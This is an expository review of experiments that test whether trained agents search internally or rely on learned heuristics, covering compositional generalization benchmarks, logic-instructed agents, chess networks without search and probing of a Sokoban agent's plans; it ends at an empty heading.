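A test can use longer sequences without introducing new words or constructions. Lake and Baroni trained networks on every SCAN command that takes up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that take 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8%. Stopping too early was part of the problem. When the experimenters gave the network the correct length of each answer, its score rose to 60.2%.

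gSCAN produced a sharper drop. The network trained on sequences of up to 15 actions, and its accuracy was 95% on new examples within that range. It fell to 19% at 16 actions, 1.7% at 17, and below 1% at 18 or more. The network had seen all of the instructions before, but now the target was further away or the task took more steps.

Failures like these are weak evidence about whether an agent searches. The gSCAN network must write out every action before it moves, and it can't see the grid along the way. An agent that could look after each step might handle any distance with the rule "keep walking until you get there", so length is a poor measure of difficulty for such an agent, whether or not it searches.

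A gSCAN split with a new direction is more informative. In training, the network learned to walk both south and west, but the target was never to the south-west of the agent. When tested on south-west targets, the network got none of the commands right. Its attention was on the correct cell, and in 63% of cases it ended in the target's row or column, usually because it walked all the way west or south and then failed to turn. A network that compared routes using a good model of turning and walking should have found the second leg, so this failure is fairly good evidence that the network did not plan its route. A pass would have been much weaker evidence of planning, because a network could also succeed without planning, by finishing one leg and then starting the other.

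### Negation and temporal logic

New logical structure, such as negation, changes how the parts of an instruction fit together. Hill and colleagues asked their agent to "find [something that is] not a box" in a room with a box and one other object. They trained it on negated instructions for some objects, then tested it on others that it had learned to find but never to avoid. After training with 6 negated words, it was right 40% of the time, worse than guessing. With 40 words it was right 60% of the time, and with 100 words 78%.

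Hill and colleagues suspect that with only six words the agent learned "not a box" as a list of the other objects in the negation training, which would not help with a new object. Training with more words seems to have pushed the agent towards a rule, much as additional verbs and sentence structures helped the transformers of Moisio and colleagues. But even perfect negation would not show how the agent reached its target.

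Linear temporal logic, or LTL, makes it possible to test far more complicated structures. An LTL instruction combines events with "and", "or" and "not", and with terms for time such as "eventually" (◇) and "always" (□). If R, G and B mean that the agent is on a red, green or blue square, then

◇(R ∧ ◇G) ∧ □¬B

means "reach red, then green, and never touch blue". Unlike a sentence in English, a formula has an exact meaning, so a program can generate as many tasks as the experimenter wants and check each result.

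*LTL2Action* (Vaezipoor, Li and colleagues, 2021) trained agents to follow such instructions. After every step, a separate program detects events and rewrites the formula to keep only what remains to be done. When the agent reaches red in the example above, "red, then green" becomes "green". A neural network takes the rewritten formula and the agent's observations as input and picks an action.

In one set of tasks, the agent moves around a seven-by-seven grid of letters and has to visit them in a partly fixed order, for example "C, A, B in that order, and D, A in that order". There are over 5 × 10^39 such tasks. Vaezipoor and colleagues then made the instructions larger than any in training. The longest sequences went from 5 letters to 15, and the maximum number of sequences to complete in parallel went from 4 to 12. An agent can't break one of these instructions, only run out of time, so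 its average reward is also its success rate:

| Agent | Same kind of task as in training | Longer sequences | More sequences in parallel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph network, rewritten formula | 100% | 97% | 98% |
| Recurrent network, rewritten formula | 100% | 29% | 99% |
| Recurrent network, original formula | 87% | 3% | 54% |
| Myopic agent | 100% | 94% | 99% |

The myopic agent does not receive the formula, only a program's label for each letter showing whether reaching it now would advance the instruction, have no effect or make the instruction impossible to satisfy. It cannot plan beyond the next letter because it has no information about what comes later. It still succeeded on 94% of the longer instructions and 99% of those with more parallel sequences, all of which were new and larger than any in its training.

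The myopic agent is therefore a useful comparator. If we gave another agent a 0.3 probability of searching and it then passed one of the longer instructions, that probability would rise only to 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.94 × 0.7), or about 0.31, where 0.94 is the chance that an agent without search passes. This calculation assumes that a searching agent never fails. The increase is small because an agent can complete almost all of these tasks by splitting the instruction into parts and carrying them out one after another.

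Success rates also don't measure how efficiently the agents work. On tasks like those in training, the graph network and the myopic agent both succeeded every time, but the graph network had a discounted reward of 0.47 and the myopic agent 0.40. Slower solutions earn less reward. At a discount of 0.94 per step, these rewards correspond to about 12 and 15 steps if each agent's episodes are all the same length. A network that reads the whole formula can choose the copy of a letter that is closer to the agent's next destination.

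Vaezipoor and colleagues also built a small example in which an agent does worse if it looks only at the next part of its instruction. One room contains a blue and a red square, the other a blue and a green square, and each door locks behind the agent. The instruction is either "blue, then red" or "blue, then green". The myopic agent succeeds half the time, because it heads for blue without knowing which room it will need, while the agent that reads the whole instruction can succeed every time.

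That agent still does not need to search. Both instructions occur in training, so the agent could learn to take one door when the instruction contains "red" and the other when it contains "green". Goals whose parts interfere like this are more useful for detecting search if the particular conflict is new to the agent.

In a second set of tasks, where the agent also had to avoid certain letters, reading the whole instruction helped less when the structure changed. The reward was 1 for success and −1 for touching a forbidden letter. On tasks like those in training, the graph network averaged 0.98 and the myopic agent 0.88. Training had at most two sequences in parallel. When the test allowed three, the graph network fell to 0.57 and the myopic agent to 0.58. Whatever the graph network had learned about looking ahead did not carry over well to the third sequence.

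### An agent with a planner outside the network

Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DeepLTL*, give the job of handling new logical structures to an ordinary program. Suppose the instruction is to reach green or yellow while always avoiding blue. The program converts it into an automaton, a kind of flowchart that tracks progress, and searches the flowchart for every way to satisfy the instruction. Here there are two, "reach green, avoiding blue" and "reach yellow, avoiding blue". A learned value function V estimates how well the agent would do with each sequence σ from its current situation s, and the agent follows the best:

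σ* = argmax over σ of V(s, σ)

If green is close but almost surrounded by blue, the agent may choose yellow. A neural network then carries out the chosen sequence. This network trains on random sequences of things to reach and avoid, and it never receives the logical formula as input.

Without further training, DeepLTL succeeded in 86% to 100% of attempts at each of 16 complex instructions. LTL2Action's success rates on the same instructions ranged from 7% to 100%. In one case, DeepLTL and another method, which learns a separate policy for each subgoal, both succeeded every time, but DeepLTL took an average of 9.5 steps and the other method took 25.6. As with the letters, the success rate alone would not have shown this difference.

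Whether DeepLTL has internal search depends on what we count as the agent. At decision time, the complete system forms candidate plans and chooses between them by predicted outcome, which fits the definition of internal search, at least at the level of subgoals. The network on its own receives a single sequence and acts on it. A tester who saw only the high success rates might attribute the hand-programmed planning to the network.

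The same arrangement makes it harder to measure how far a test is from training. A formula may be unlike anything in training, but the program may break it down into an ordinary sequence for the network, such as "yellow, avoiding blue". Experimenters should therefore measure the distance from training of both the original instruction and the input that reaches the network.

### Combining learned values

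*A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) shows how an agent can also solve new logical combinations of tasks by combining values it has already learned, without searching through a formula or a set of plans.

One test of the method uses a building with four rooms, where a task is to reach the centre of any room on a list. The agent learns two base tasks, reaching either top room and reaching either left room. For every room g, including those the current task does not ask for, it learns an extended value Q̄(s, g, a), which is the total reward it will get if it takes action a in state s and then finishes in room g. An ordinary value function would give only the reward the agent can expect from the nearest suitable room.

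New tasks then need only arithmetic. For each state, room and action:

- the value for "A or B" is the larger of the two values;
- the value for "A and B" is the smaller;
- the value for "not A" is Q̄_all + Q̄_none − Q̄_A.

Q̄_all is the value when every room is on the list, and Q̄_none is the value when none is.

As an example, suppose each step costs 0.1, finishing in a listed room earns 2, and finishing in an unlisted room earns nothing. The agent is in the top-left room, two steps from its centre. The new task is "neither top nor left", which leaves only the bottom-right room, a room that neither base task rewards. The values for the best action towards each room are:

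| Room | Steps | Top | Left | Top or left | All | None | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Top right | 7 | 1.3 | −0.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Bottom left | 9 | −0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Bottom right | 15 | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

For the bottom-right room, the last column is 0.5 + (−1.5) − (−1.5) = 0.5. This is the highest value in the column, so the agent takes the shortest route to that room.

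The agent learned in training how to cross the building to a room that it was never rewarded for reaching, because the learning procedure updates the values for every room the agent has come across, whatever the current task. To an outside observer, the trip looks like an impressive zero-shot success. The agent does compare four destinations by their predicted reward, which might count as a very small search under a generous definition, but it doesn't work out a route or predict what will happen along the way.

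With K base tasks, the agent can solve up to 2^(2^K) combinations, which is 16 for two tasks and over 4 billion for five. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also applied the method to a video game that the agent sees as an image. After learning to collect blue objects and to collect squares, the agent could collect blue squares, or objects that were blue or square but not both, without further training.

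Even the base tasks are unnecessary. In *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026) apply the logic to the list of goals before the agent acts, then take each value from either "All" or "None". In the example, "neither top nor left" leaves only the bottom-right room. Taking that room's value from the "All" column and the other three from "None" gives 0.5, −0.2, −0.7 and −0.9, as before. In their experiments, which included images and continuous control, learning additional base tasks did not improve performance.

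The combined values are guaranteed to be optimal only under several assumptions. All tasks must share the same states, actions and consequences of actions, and those consequences must be deterministic. Rewards may differ between tasks only at the goals where an episode can end. For the full algebra, each of these goals must also give one of only two rewards, as in the example. Under these assumptions, a task can be "red or blue", but "red, then blue" needs an additional mechanism to track progress.

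Nangue Tasse and colleagues report that breaking some of the assumptions did little harm in their experiments, and that the results were still optimal or nearly optimal when actions had uncertain effects. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof give a counterexample showing that this doesn't always hold. With uncertain effects, the best solution may require a number of policies that grows exponentially with the number of goals. For example, suppose a push that usually lands the cube on purple sometimes lands it on blue. Whether the agent should push then depends on whether blue is also on the list, so it can't judge the push from the value of purple alone.

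The assumption that actions always have the same consequences matters most for the player on the ledge. If it has learned to get the cube to each floor by way of the ramp, the algebra lets it handle any combination of colours. If the ramp is then removed, the value it learned for the purple floor is wrong, and the player goes to where the ramp used to be even when given the simple goal "purple".

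## Choosing goals that separate search from learned heuristics

The missing ramp makes a good test because the player's usual way of reaching the purple floor stops working while the instruction stays the same. Experimenters can build more goals like this by combining parts so that doing one in the usual way makes another impossible. A player that does each part as it comes will often make this mistake, which a player that looks ahead can avoid.

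A low score on such a goal could also come from something like poor aim or an unfamiliar word. Each interference goal therefore needs a matched control, which is a goal with the same words, skills and number of steps, but with parts that don't interfere with each other. If the player does well on the control and badly on the interference goal, the interference probably caused the low score.

### One feasible order out of 24

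Suppose a room has red, blue, green and yellow floors, each behind its own open door, and the goal is to put a cube of the matching colour on each floor. Cubes lock in place on arrival. Three of the floors are switches, and wires painted on the ground show which door each switch shuts for good. A cube on blue shuts the red door, a cube on green shuts the blue door, and a cube on yellow shuts the green door. The player must deliver red, blue, green and yellow in that order, and the other 23 orders fail. In the control, the same switches shut the doors of empty cupboards, so any order works.

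If the player completes each delivery 90% of the time, it completes all four about 66% of the time (0.9^4). On the control, it scores 66% whatever order it chooses. On the interference goal, a player that finds the order by searching also scores 66%, but one that picks an order at random scores

0.9^4 / 24 ≈ 2.7%

If these were the only two possible players, a single success on the interference goal would raise the probability of search from 0.3 to 0.91. A success on the control would leave it at 0.3.

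A real player will probably score in between. Dividing its score on the interference goal by its score on the control corrects for clumsiness and estimates how often it chose a workable order. A player that scores 46% on the interference goal and 66% on the control chose a workable order about 70% of the time, compared with 4% for random choice. It makes sense to run the control first, because a player that managed each delivery only half the time would score 6% on the control and could score no more than 6% on the interference goal, even if it always chose a workable order.

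### Learned ordering rules

Choosing at random is too weak an alternative to search, because training may have taught the player a rule for ordering the cubes. It might deliver them in the order the instruction lists them, or start with the nearest. If that rule gives the one feasible order, the player scores 66% without searching, and the score no longer distinguishes search from a learned heuristic.

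The experimenter can catch this by rewiring the switches. The same room and instruction can require any of the 24 orders, depending on which floor shuts which door:

| How the player orders its deliveries | Control | Wiring that requires red, blue, green, yellow | Average over all 24 wirings |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 66% | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Always red, blue, green, yellow | 66% | 66% | 2.7% |
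| Never shuts a door it still needs | 66% | 66% | 66% |
| Searches for a workable order | 66% | 66% | 66% |

With 20 episodes for each wiring, or 480 in all, a searching player would succeed about 315 times. The random player and the fixed-order player would each succeed about 13 times, but the random player's successes would be scattered across the wirings, while the fixed-order player's would all come from one. The two can therefore be told apart by their scores on each wiring, but not by their averages. These scores can also show partial rules. For example, a player that always leaves yellow until last and otherwise chooses at random would score 11% on the six wirings where yellow comes last and zero on the rest.

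Rewiring alone won't detect a rule like "nearest first" if the nearest floor is always the right one to start with. The floor positions and word order also have to vary, so that neither predicts the answer.

The third player in the table is harder to distinguish from one that searches. Before each delivery, it checks whether the switch would shut a door it still needs, and if so, it picks another cube. This rule works for all 24 wirings, even though the player never compares two plans. In *LTL2Action*, a program gave the myopic agent similar warnings.

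To defeat such a rule, the goal must allow a mistake that looks harmless when the player makes it. Suppose the red and blue cubes each fit floors 1 and 2, and the green cube fits floors 1 and 3. If the player puts green on floor 1, a check of one cube at a time finds nothing wrong, because red and blue can each still go on floor 2. But floor 2 can hold only one of them. For the control, the experimenter can let the blue cube fit a fourth floor as well, so that putting green on floor 1 is no longer a mistake.

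Training could also teach a rule for this conflict if it came up often enough. Experimenters should check the log of training goals for similar conflicts and test several kinds that don't appear there. The more unfamiliar kinds of conflict an agent handles, the less plausible it is that the agent has a suitable rule for each.

### Irreversible moves

Making mistakes permanent forces the player to search before it acts. If the doors could reopen and the cubes could move again, the player could try one order after another, as the XLand agent did when it kept shuffling its cubes until an arrangement worked.

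*Subgoal-Guided Policy Heuristic Search with Learned Subgoals* (Tuero, Buro and Lelis, 2025) uses two puzzles in which some moves can't be undone. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so a box in a corner may stay there for good. In Box-World, a room contains coloured keys and locked boxes. Opening a box uses up the key and yields another, and the player has to open the right sequence of boxes to reach the goal. Some boxes start a side branch that leads nowhere, and a player that uses its key on one of these can get stuck. A matched control for Box-World would return each key after use. The shortest solution would be the same, but opening a wrong box would only delay the player.

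A heuristic can succeed even when some moves are irreversible. In Spanner, a standard problem for planning programs, a worker walks one way down a corridor to a gate with loose nuts, picking up spanners that each work only once. If the worker leaves too many behind, the task becomes impossible. Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner (2026) point out in *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning* that the simple rule of picking up every spanner along the way generalizes very well. Their trained network solved all 90 test problems without searching, although the largest had 833 objects and the largest in training had 28. The task would be a better test for search if the worker could carry only a few spanners and each fitted different nuts.

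### Detours and longer routes

A detour goal requires the player to move away from its target before reaching it. For example, the purple floor might be four steps away behind a wall, with a twelve-step route around the wall. A suitable control also has a twelve-step route with the same number of turns, but each step brings the player closer to the target.

Goals that require a detour reveal which agents just head for the target. In *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?* (2026), four language models had to write out the shortest route through a maze, and they most often failed by following the straight-line direction and ignoring the walls. They did much better when the prompt told them to pay attention to the maze's structure and reflect on their route.

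An agent can also handle many detours with the rule "keep one hand on the wall", which gets it through any maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary. Placing the target beside a free-standing block of walls makes this rule fail, because the agent can follow the outer wall forever without coming near the target.

Matching route length is important because length can lower scores by itself. In *Generalization in LLM Problem Solving*, Tong, Ye and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of length separately from the effect of new surroundings. They trained a small transformer to write out the shortest route between two points on a grid map with some connections blocked. The training routes came from a single map and had at most 20 steps. On other maps, the network found a shortest route more than 90% of the time when the route was no longer than those in training. Its success rate fell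 to 77% on routes of 21 to 30 steps and 53% on routes of 31 to 40. An experimenter who compared a 35-step detour with a 15-step direct route might see a similar drop and wrongly blame the detour.

Before learning about shortest routes, the network trained on 10 million random walks across all the maps, including the test maps. This taught it which points were connected, though it couldn't yet produce a shortest route. Only the task of finding shortest routes on the test maps was new, so the network's success there is weaker evidence of planning on distant goals than success on entirely unfamiliar maps would be.

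Tong and colleagues suggest that the network transfers a heuristic of moving to a neighbouring point closer to the destination. They trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, to predict how many steps remained on the shortest route. The probe sorted the distances into ten ranges and was right up to 86% of the time on a map it had not trained on. If an agent can judge path distance well from each neighbouring point, it can find its way around any wall by stepping to the one with the shortest remaining path, without comparing whole routes. Detours therefore reveal whether an agent relies on straight-line distance, but they may not distinguish a good learned estimate of path distance from search.

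To find out why the longer routes failed, Tong and colleagues cut each one into two pieces short enough for the network to handle. For routes of 31 to 40 steps, the network solved both pieces separately 80% of the time, but in those cases it got the whole route right only 59% of the time. These failures don't rule out planning, even though a planner that could find both halves might be expected to join them. The network had to write out every step in a single attempt, and a planner with limited look-ahead could have failed too.

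Making routes of 32 or 34 steps about 1% of the training data largely fixed the problem, raising success on 30-step routes to nearly 90%. Much larger numbers of 22- and 24-step routes helped only a little, and 80-step routes made performance worse. One possible explanation is that the network's distance estimates did not extend far beyond its training routes, but Tong and colleagues did not test this. Sampling ten answers and keeping the shortest raised the scores, but they still fell steeply as routes got longer.

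The abstract *Decomposing Extrapolative Problem Solving* describes the same two kinds of test, in an environment called "Map Worlds", and reports similar findings. It is probably an earlier version of the same study, so it shouldn't count as an independent replication.

### Familiar tools for unfamiliar purposes

Suppose the player learned in training to use a slab as a ramp. In the test, the goal is to leave a sphere on a purple floor. The floor slopes, so the sphere will roll off unless the player first puts the slab across the lower edge. In the control, the goal has the same wording, but the purple floor is level and one storey up, and the player uses the slab as a ramp to carry the sphere there. Both tasks require the player to fetch and place a slab and then a sphere, and the experimenter can adjust the distances so that both tasks take equally long.

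The experimenter should not mention the slab in the instruction, because "put the slab at the edge, then the sphere on purple" would give the player the plan. That detailed instruction is still useful as a separate test. A player that succeeds with it but not with the original instruction can carry out the plan but couldn't come up with it.

The agent must also have had a chance to learn that slabs stop rolling spheres, for instance because spheres sometimes bumped into slabs during training. Otherwise, even an excellent planner would have no reason to try blocking a sphere with a slab. The experimenter should record whether the first placement works, because an agent might throw slabs around until one lands in the right place, as the XLand agent may have done with its improvised ramp.

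PushWorld, a puzzle benchmark with tools and movable obstacles, comes closest to this kind of test among the experiments described here. Its puzzles resemble Sokoban but have irregularly shaped objects, some of which have no target position. It doesn't systematically pair familiar and unfamiliar uses of the same tool, so it can't isolate the effect of using a tool for a new purpose.

### Comparator agents

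The predictions so far assume we know how searching and non-searching agents would behave. The experimenter can run comparator agents, which are built either to search or not to search, on the same goals as the agent under test. Their scores can partly replace guesses about how often each kind of agent would pass.

The cleanest comparison uses the same trained network with and without search. Aichmüller and colleagues trained networks to estimate how many steps it would take to reach the goal if the agent took each available action. Without search, the agent takes the action with the lowest estimate at every step. With search, the same estimates guide a version of A* that explores many sequences of actions in an exact model of the puzzle before the agent moves.

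The last column of this table shows how much a pass would multiply the odds that an agent searches, if the two versions were typical of agents with and without search:

| Test | Without search | With search | Effect of a pass on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 681 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | × 1.5 |
| The Witness, a puzzle game | 667 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | × 1.5 |
| PushWorld, Level 0 | 93 of 200 | 200 of 200 | × 2.2 |
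| PushWorld, Level 1 | 5 of 63 | 48 of 63 | × 9.6 |
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | × 0.8 |

The PushWorld network trained only on Level 0 puzzles, which are generated by a program. People designed the Level 1 puzzles, which have larger and more varied shapes. The network alone almost always failed on Level 1, but its estimates were still good enough to guide a search. Level 1 is therefore the best of these tests for telling the two kinds of agent apart.

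In Blocksworld, where the task is to rearrange stacks of blocks, the searching version did worse. The largest training problem had 29 blocks and the largest test problem had 488. Aichmüller and colleagues stopped each search after an hour or 10,000 expansions, each of which works out what could follow from one position. With so many blocks to move, the search often hit one of these limits before it found a plan. They also found that the network was worse at comparing positions from different parts of the search, which A* requires, than at ranking the actions available in one position. Huge problems can therefore be easier for a good heuristic than for a planner, and success on them may be slight evidence against search.

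Unlike a trained agent, the searching version had a perfect model of the puzzle and up to five hours for each PushWorld problem. An agent that had to learn its own model and act in real time might solve far fewer than 48 of the Level 1 puzzles even if it searched.

The number of expansions also shows how much search a goal requires. In Tuero and colleagues' BoulderDash puzzles, the player finds keys, opens rooms, collects diamonds and leaves through an exit. They trained five search programs on levels with one key, then tested them on levels where the player had to open two doors in a row with two keys. The four that guided their search with a learned policy solved all 100 levels. The fifth, a version of A* guided only by a learned estimate of the remaining distance, solved 73. It had trained on shorter problems, so its estimates may have been unreliable for longer ones.

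The best program needed only 71 expansions on average to find 70-step solutions to the two-key levels, so it hardly considered any alternatives. Tuero and colleagues conclude that its learned policy could almost solve these levels by itself. On PushWorld's Level 1, by comparison, the searching version of Aichmüller and colleagues' network needed about 3,800 expansions to find 26-step solutions. Two-key levels are therefore a poor test for search, even though they are outside the training range. The second key makes the task longer, but collecting it doesn't interfere with anything else.

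Programs that search explicitly can also fail completely. Two of the five programs were trained and tested on harder BoulderDash levels and solved none of the 100 test levels, even with a limit of 512,000 expansions each. They had solved hardly any of the training levels in the 16 hours allowed, so they never learned useful guidance. When a search program is used for comparison, its failures can be evidence about a goal only if its training worked.

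### Chess without explicit search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess without explicitly looking ahead, which people often think the game requires. They took positions from 10 million human games and used the chess engine Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move, which produced about 15 billion estimates. They then trained a transformer to predict these estimates. It plays the legal move with the highest predicted chance of winning.

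The largest network reached a rating of 2895 against human players in fast online games, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, counting only those where it got every move right. Memory can't explain this, because only 1.33% of the puzzles started from positions in the training data. AlphaZero solved 95.6% with its usual tree search.

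The ratings slightly overstate how well the network plays on its own. In clearly winning positions, it sometimes switched between different ways of winning and never finished the game. So when the network rated its top five moves as almost certain to win, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish, which does search, confirm this and choose among them.

The strength of the evidence from a solved chess puzzle also depends heavily on the comparator. Without tree search, AlphaZero's policy network, which suggests moves, solved 56.1% of the puzzles, and its value network, which evaluates positions, solved 82.0%. A solved puzzle would multiply the odds of search by 1.7 if the full program is compared with the policy network, but by only 1.2 if it is compared with the value network. For Leela Chess Zero, a similar program, the value network solved 95.9% without search and the full program solved 99.6%,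 so a solved puzzle would be almost no evidence of search.

Whole games separated Leela with search from Leela without it more clearly than single puzzles did. In a tournament, Leela was rated 2418 with its value network alone and 2858 with search. Under the usual rating formula, a player with that advantage would win about 93% of the points. Small mistakes can add up over a long game, so a test with many connected decisions may reveal a difference that single puzzles miss.

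These results all concern one fixed goal, winning at chess. Stockfish searched to produce the training data, and the network learned to approximate the results of that search. The network doesn't take a goal as input, so the experiment doesn't test whether it could do as well with a new one.

Ruoss and colleagues' network runs no external search, but it may still look ahead internally. They note that transformers may learn to carry out repeated steps of computation, like those of a search, from one layer to the next. With the network's total size held fixed, puzzle accuracy was 55% with 2 layers, 41% with 4, 80% with 8 and 81% with 16, and it did not improve with 32. Internal lookahead could explain why depth clearly helped, but extra layers can also help a network recognize complicated patterns.

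A network without a search program attached may therefore still search internally, so it is safer to use a comparison agent that lacks the information planning would need, as Vaezipoor and colleagues did with their myopic agent.

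## Checking for search inside an agent that passes

An agent that passes a well-chosen test may still have relied on a heuristic that nobody thought to rule out. An experimenter with access to the agent's network can look for more direct evidence of search. If the agent searches, its network should contain candidate plans, the plans should change before the agent acts, and its actions should depend on them.

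Bush, Chung and colleagues checked for each of these in an agent that plays the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban (*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). They read plans from the network's activity, watched the plans form, and then altered them to see whether the agent's behaviour changed to match.

The agent's design comes from *An investigation of model-free planning* (2019), in which Guez and colleagues used a fairly general network with no model of the game and no built-in planning procedure, so any planning had to be learned through ordinary reinforcement learning. Each of the network's three layers has a memory laid out like the board, with 32 numbers for each of the 64 squares. The network runs through its layers three times before every move, and Bush and colleagues could inspect the memory after each pass.

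### Reading plans from the network

Bush and colleagues guessed that a network that plans in Sokoban would represent what is going to happen on each square. They trained probes to predict the direction in which a box will next leave each square and the direction from which the player will next step onto it. Each prediction is one of up, down, left, right or never. The smallest probes take as input only the 32 numbers for one square in one layer and have 160 parameters, so they are far too simple to solve the puzzle themselves.

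Even a simple probe might pick up clues visible on the board, such as a box next to a target. Bush and colleagues therefore trained baseline probes on the raw board instead of the network's memory. They scored both kinds of probe with F1, which combines how often an answer such as "left" is correct with the share of true "left" squares the probe finds, and has a maximum of 1. Plain accuracy would be misleading because most squares never have a box pushed off them, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right.

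The table gives the range of scores over the four directions, using the network's second layer:

| What the probe predicts | What it sees | Network's memory | Raw board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box pushes | One square | 0.91–0.93 | 0–0.31 |
| Box pushes | 3-by-3 patch | 0.93–0.94 | 0.40–0.42 |
| Player's steps | One square | 0.82–0.83 | 0–0.23 |
| Player's steps | 3-by-3 patch | 0.86–0.87 | 0.33–0.35 |

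The one-square baseline can predict very little, since an empty square looks the same wherever it is. The 3-by-3 baseline is a fairer comparison, but it still does much worse than a probe that reads a single square of the network's memory. So the network has computed a good deal about where the boxes will go, and it stores the result square by square.

The scores don't show how the network produced the route. An amortized policy could produce a whole route at once from a learned mapping, and a probe would decode it just as easily. The experimenter has to examine what happens before the network selects a plan to find out whether it evaluates more than one.

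### Watching plans form and change

The probes' predictions, when drawn on the board as arrows, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets. Bush and colleagues tracked how these arrows changed over the agent's first few internal steps in hand-made levels. In one level, the arrows first lead from a box down a corridor to the nearest target. Pushing the box along that route would block the corridor and cut the player off from another box. Over the next few internal steps, the arrows change to a longer route that leaves the corridor open. In other levels, the arrows lead from two boxes to the same target at first, then change to lead from one of the boxes to a different target.

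The routes grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, often several at a time. Bush and colleagues compare this to bidirectional search, which starts from both ends and stops when the two halves meet. This can greatly reduce the number of routes to consider. If every step offers three choices, there are 59,049 routes of ten steps, but only 486 routes of five steps from the two ends combined.

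Bush and colleagues also changed some levels during play. When a new wall blocked a planned route, the arrows changed to show a route around it. When a wall disappeared and opened a shorter route, the agent switched to it in three of the five examples and kept to the longer route in the other two. They suggest that the network may treat some routes as complete and stop searching for better ones.

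These examples are good evidence that the network revises its plans, but Bush and colleagues chose them as illustrations and describe them as qualitative. They don't report how often such revisions happen in ordinary levels.

### Plans on a board with no player

Bush and colleagues also removed the player from some levels. Training had never included such a board, and without a player, no box could move. In all five examples they show, the arrows still formed routes from boxes to targets. They take this as evidence of a learned search procedure that tries to connect boxes with targets on any board that has both. On some of these boards, the network later stopped representing any plan, and they can't explain why.

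The result is evidence against the idea that the arrows are just a by-product of the player's next move. But a much simpler process than search could also produce them. Suppose the network applies one rule to every square: if an arrow points here from a neighbouring square and there is no wall, continue it in the same direction. Applied forward from each box and backward from each target, this rule would produce growing routes whether or not the board had a player.

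The missing player may even be evidence for the simple rule. A box moves only if the player gets behind it, so a search with an accurate model of Sokoban should find no route without a player. But the network may plan the boxes' routes first and fill in the player's steps later, as Bush and colleagues suspect it generally does. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found more direct evidence by examining the weights of another agent with the same design. The network does extend its paths with local rules, but it does more than that:

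1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets by starting short paths there.
2. Others extend each path square by square, forward from boxes and backward from targets, with a preference for going straight.
3. Walls produce negative values that spread back along a path and erase it, which lets an alternative grow.
4. When paths in different directions compete for the same square, they suppress each other until the strongest wins.

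This network's rules count as internal search because they extend paths, drop those that lead into walls, and choose among the rest. Extending paths alone would not be enough. The rules are local, but local rules can carry out a search. For example, a standard way to find the shortest route through a maze is to let a wave spread from the exit, one square at a time.

To test the third mechanism, Taufeeque and colleagues made the values at some walls positive. In one level, the planned path then ran through the wall. In a larger test drawn from 512 levels, the same change kept a path from fading 85% of the time in the parts of the network that store distant moves, and 49% of the time in the parts that store imminent ones.

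They also tested how the network chooses between two workable paths. They planted two unfinished paths in its memory, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to complete. The network chose the longer one. When they left three squares to complete on the longer path and two on the shorter, it chose the shorter. The network normally picks short paths because they connect first, and it doesn't seem to compare their lengths.

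Researchers can reasonably disagree about whether this is selection by predicted consequences. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) concluded with low confidence that the network does not search. They found no estimate of how good each plan was and no sign of several plans at once. The 2025 analysis did find competing paths, and it describes the network as an agent that optimizes internally. It seems fair to call this internal search, since the network forms several candidate paths and rejects some because of where they would lead. But the search is narrow, because the network predicts little more than whether a path reaches a target or runs into a wall.

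### Altering the plan

A probe can find information that the network never uses, so the third check is to change the plan and see what the agent does. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which the player could take a short or a long path, and another 200 in which a box could. Without intervention, the agent used the short path. The researchers then changed the network's memory by adding the pattern that the probes had learned for "never" to squares on the short path, and the pattern for the correct direction to the start of the long path. They counted an intervention as successful only if the agent then solved the level using the long path.

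| Layer | Player's path | Random change | Box's path | Random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random changes were of similar size, so disruption to the network can't explain most of the effect. The agent's behaviour depends on the plan in its memory. But an agent without search might be just as easy to steer if it stored a route and followed it.

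Another of their experiments is more informative about how the parts of a plan affect each other. In 200 further levels, one box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, and another box is at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor for good. The agent made this mistake in every level if it had to move immediately. Bush and colleagues then added to its memory only that the player would later step onto the entrance square. With this change, the agent could first push the box out of the way and solve levels it had otherwise failed. The added information didn't include where to push the box, so the agent must have adjusted that part of the plan to fit the rest.

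Interventions are less reliable on ordinary levels. In about 24,000 situations from standard hard levels, Taufeeque and colleagues (the 2024 team) could change the direction of a box push as intended 49.3% of the time. The agent mostly resisted when the new push would obviously get a box stuck. The success rate rose to 82.5% when they counted an attempt as successful if any of the three other directions worked. The same kind of change to the player's planned steps worked only 7.1% of the time, or 20.7% by the looser count.

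A higher success rate in changing an agent's moves is not always better evidence of planning. In the 2025 study, Taufeeque and colleagues could change the agent's next action 99.7% of the time by altering the part of the network that holds the chosen move. That would work in almost any network, including one that never plans. It is stronger evidence of search if the agent adapts its earlier moves when a move planned for much later is changed.

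### Extra time to think

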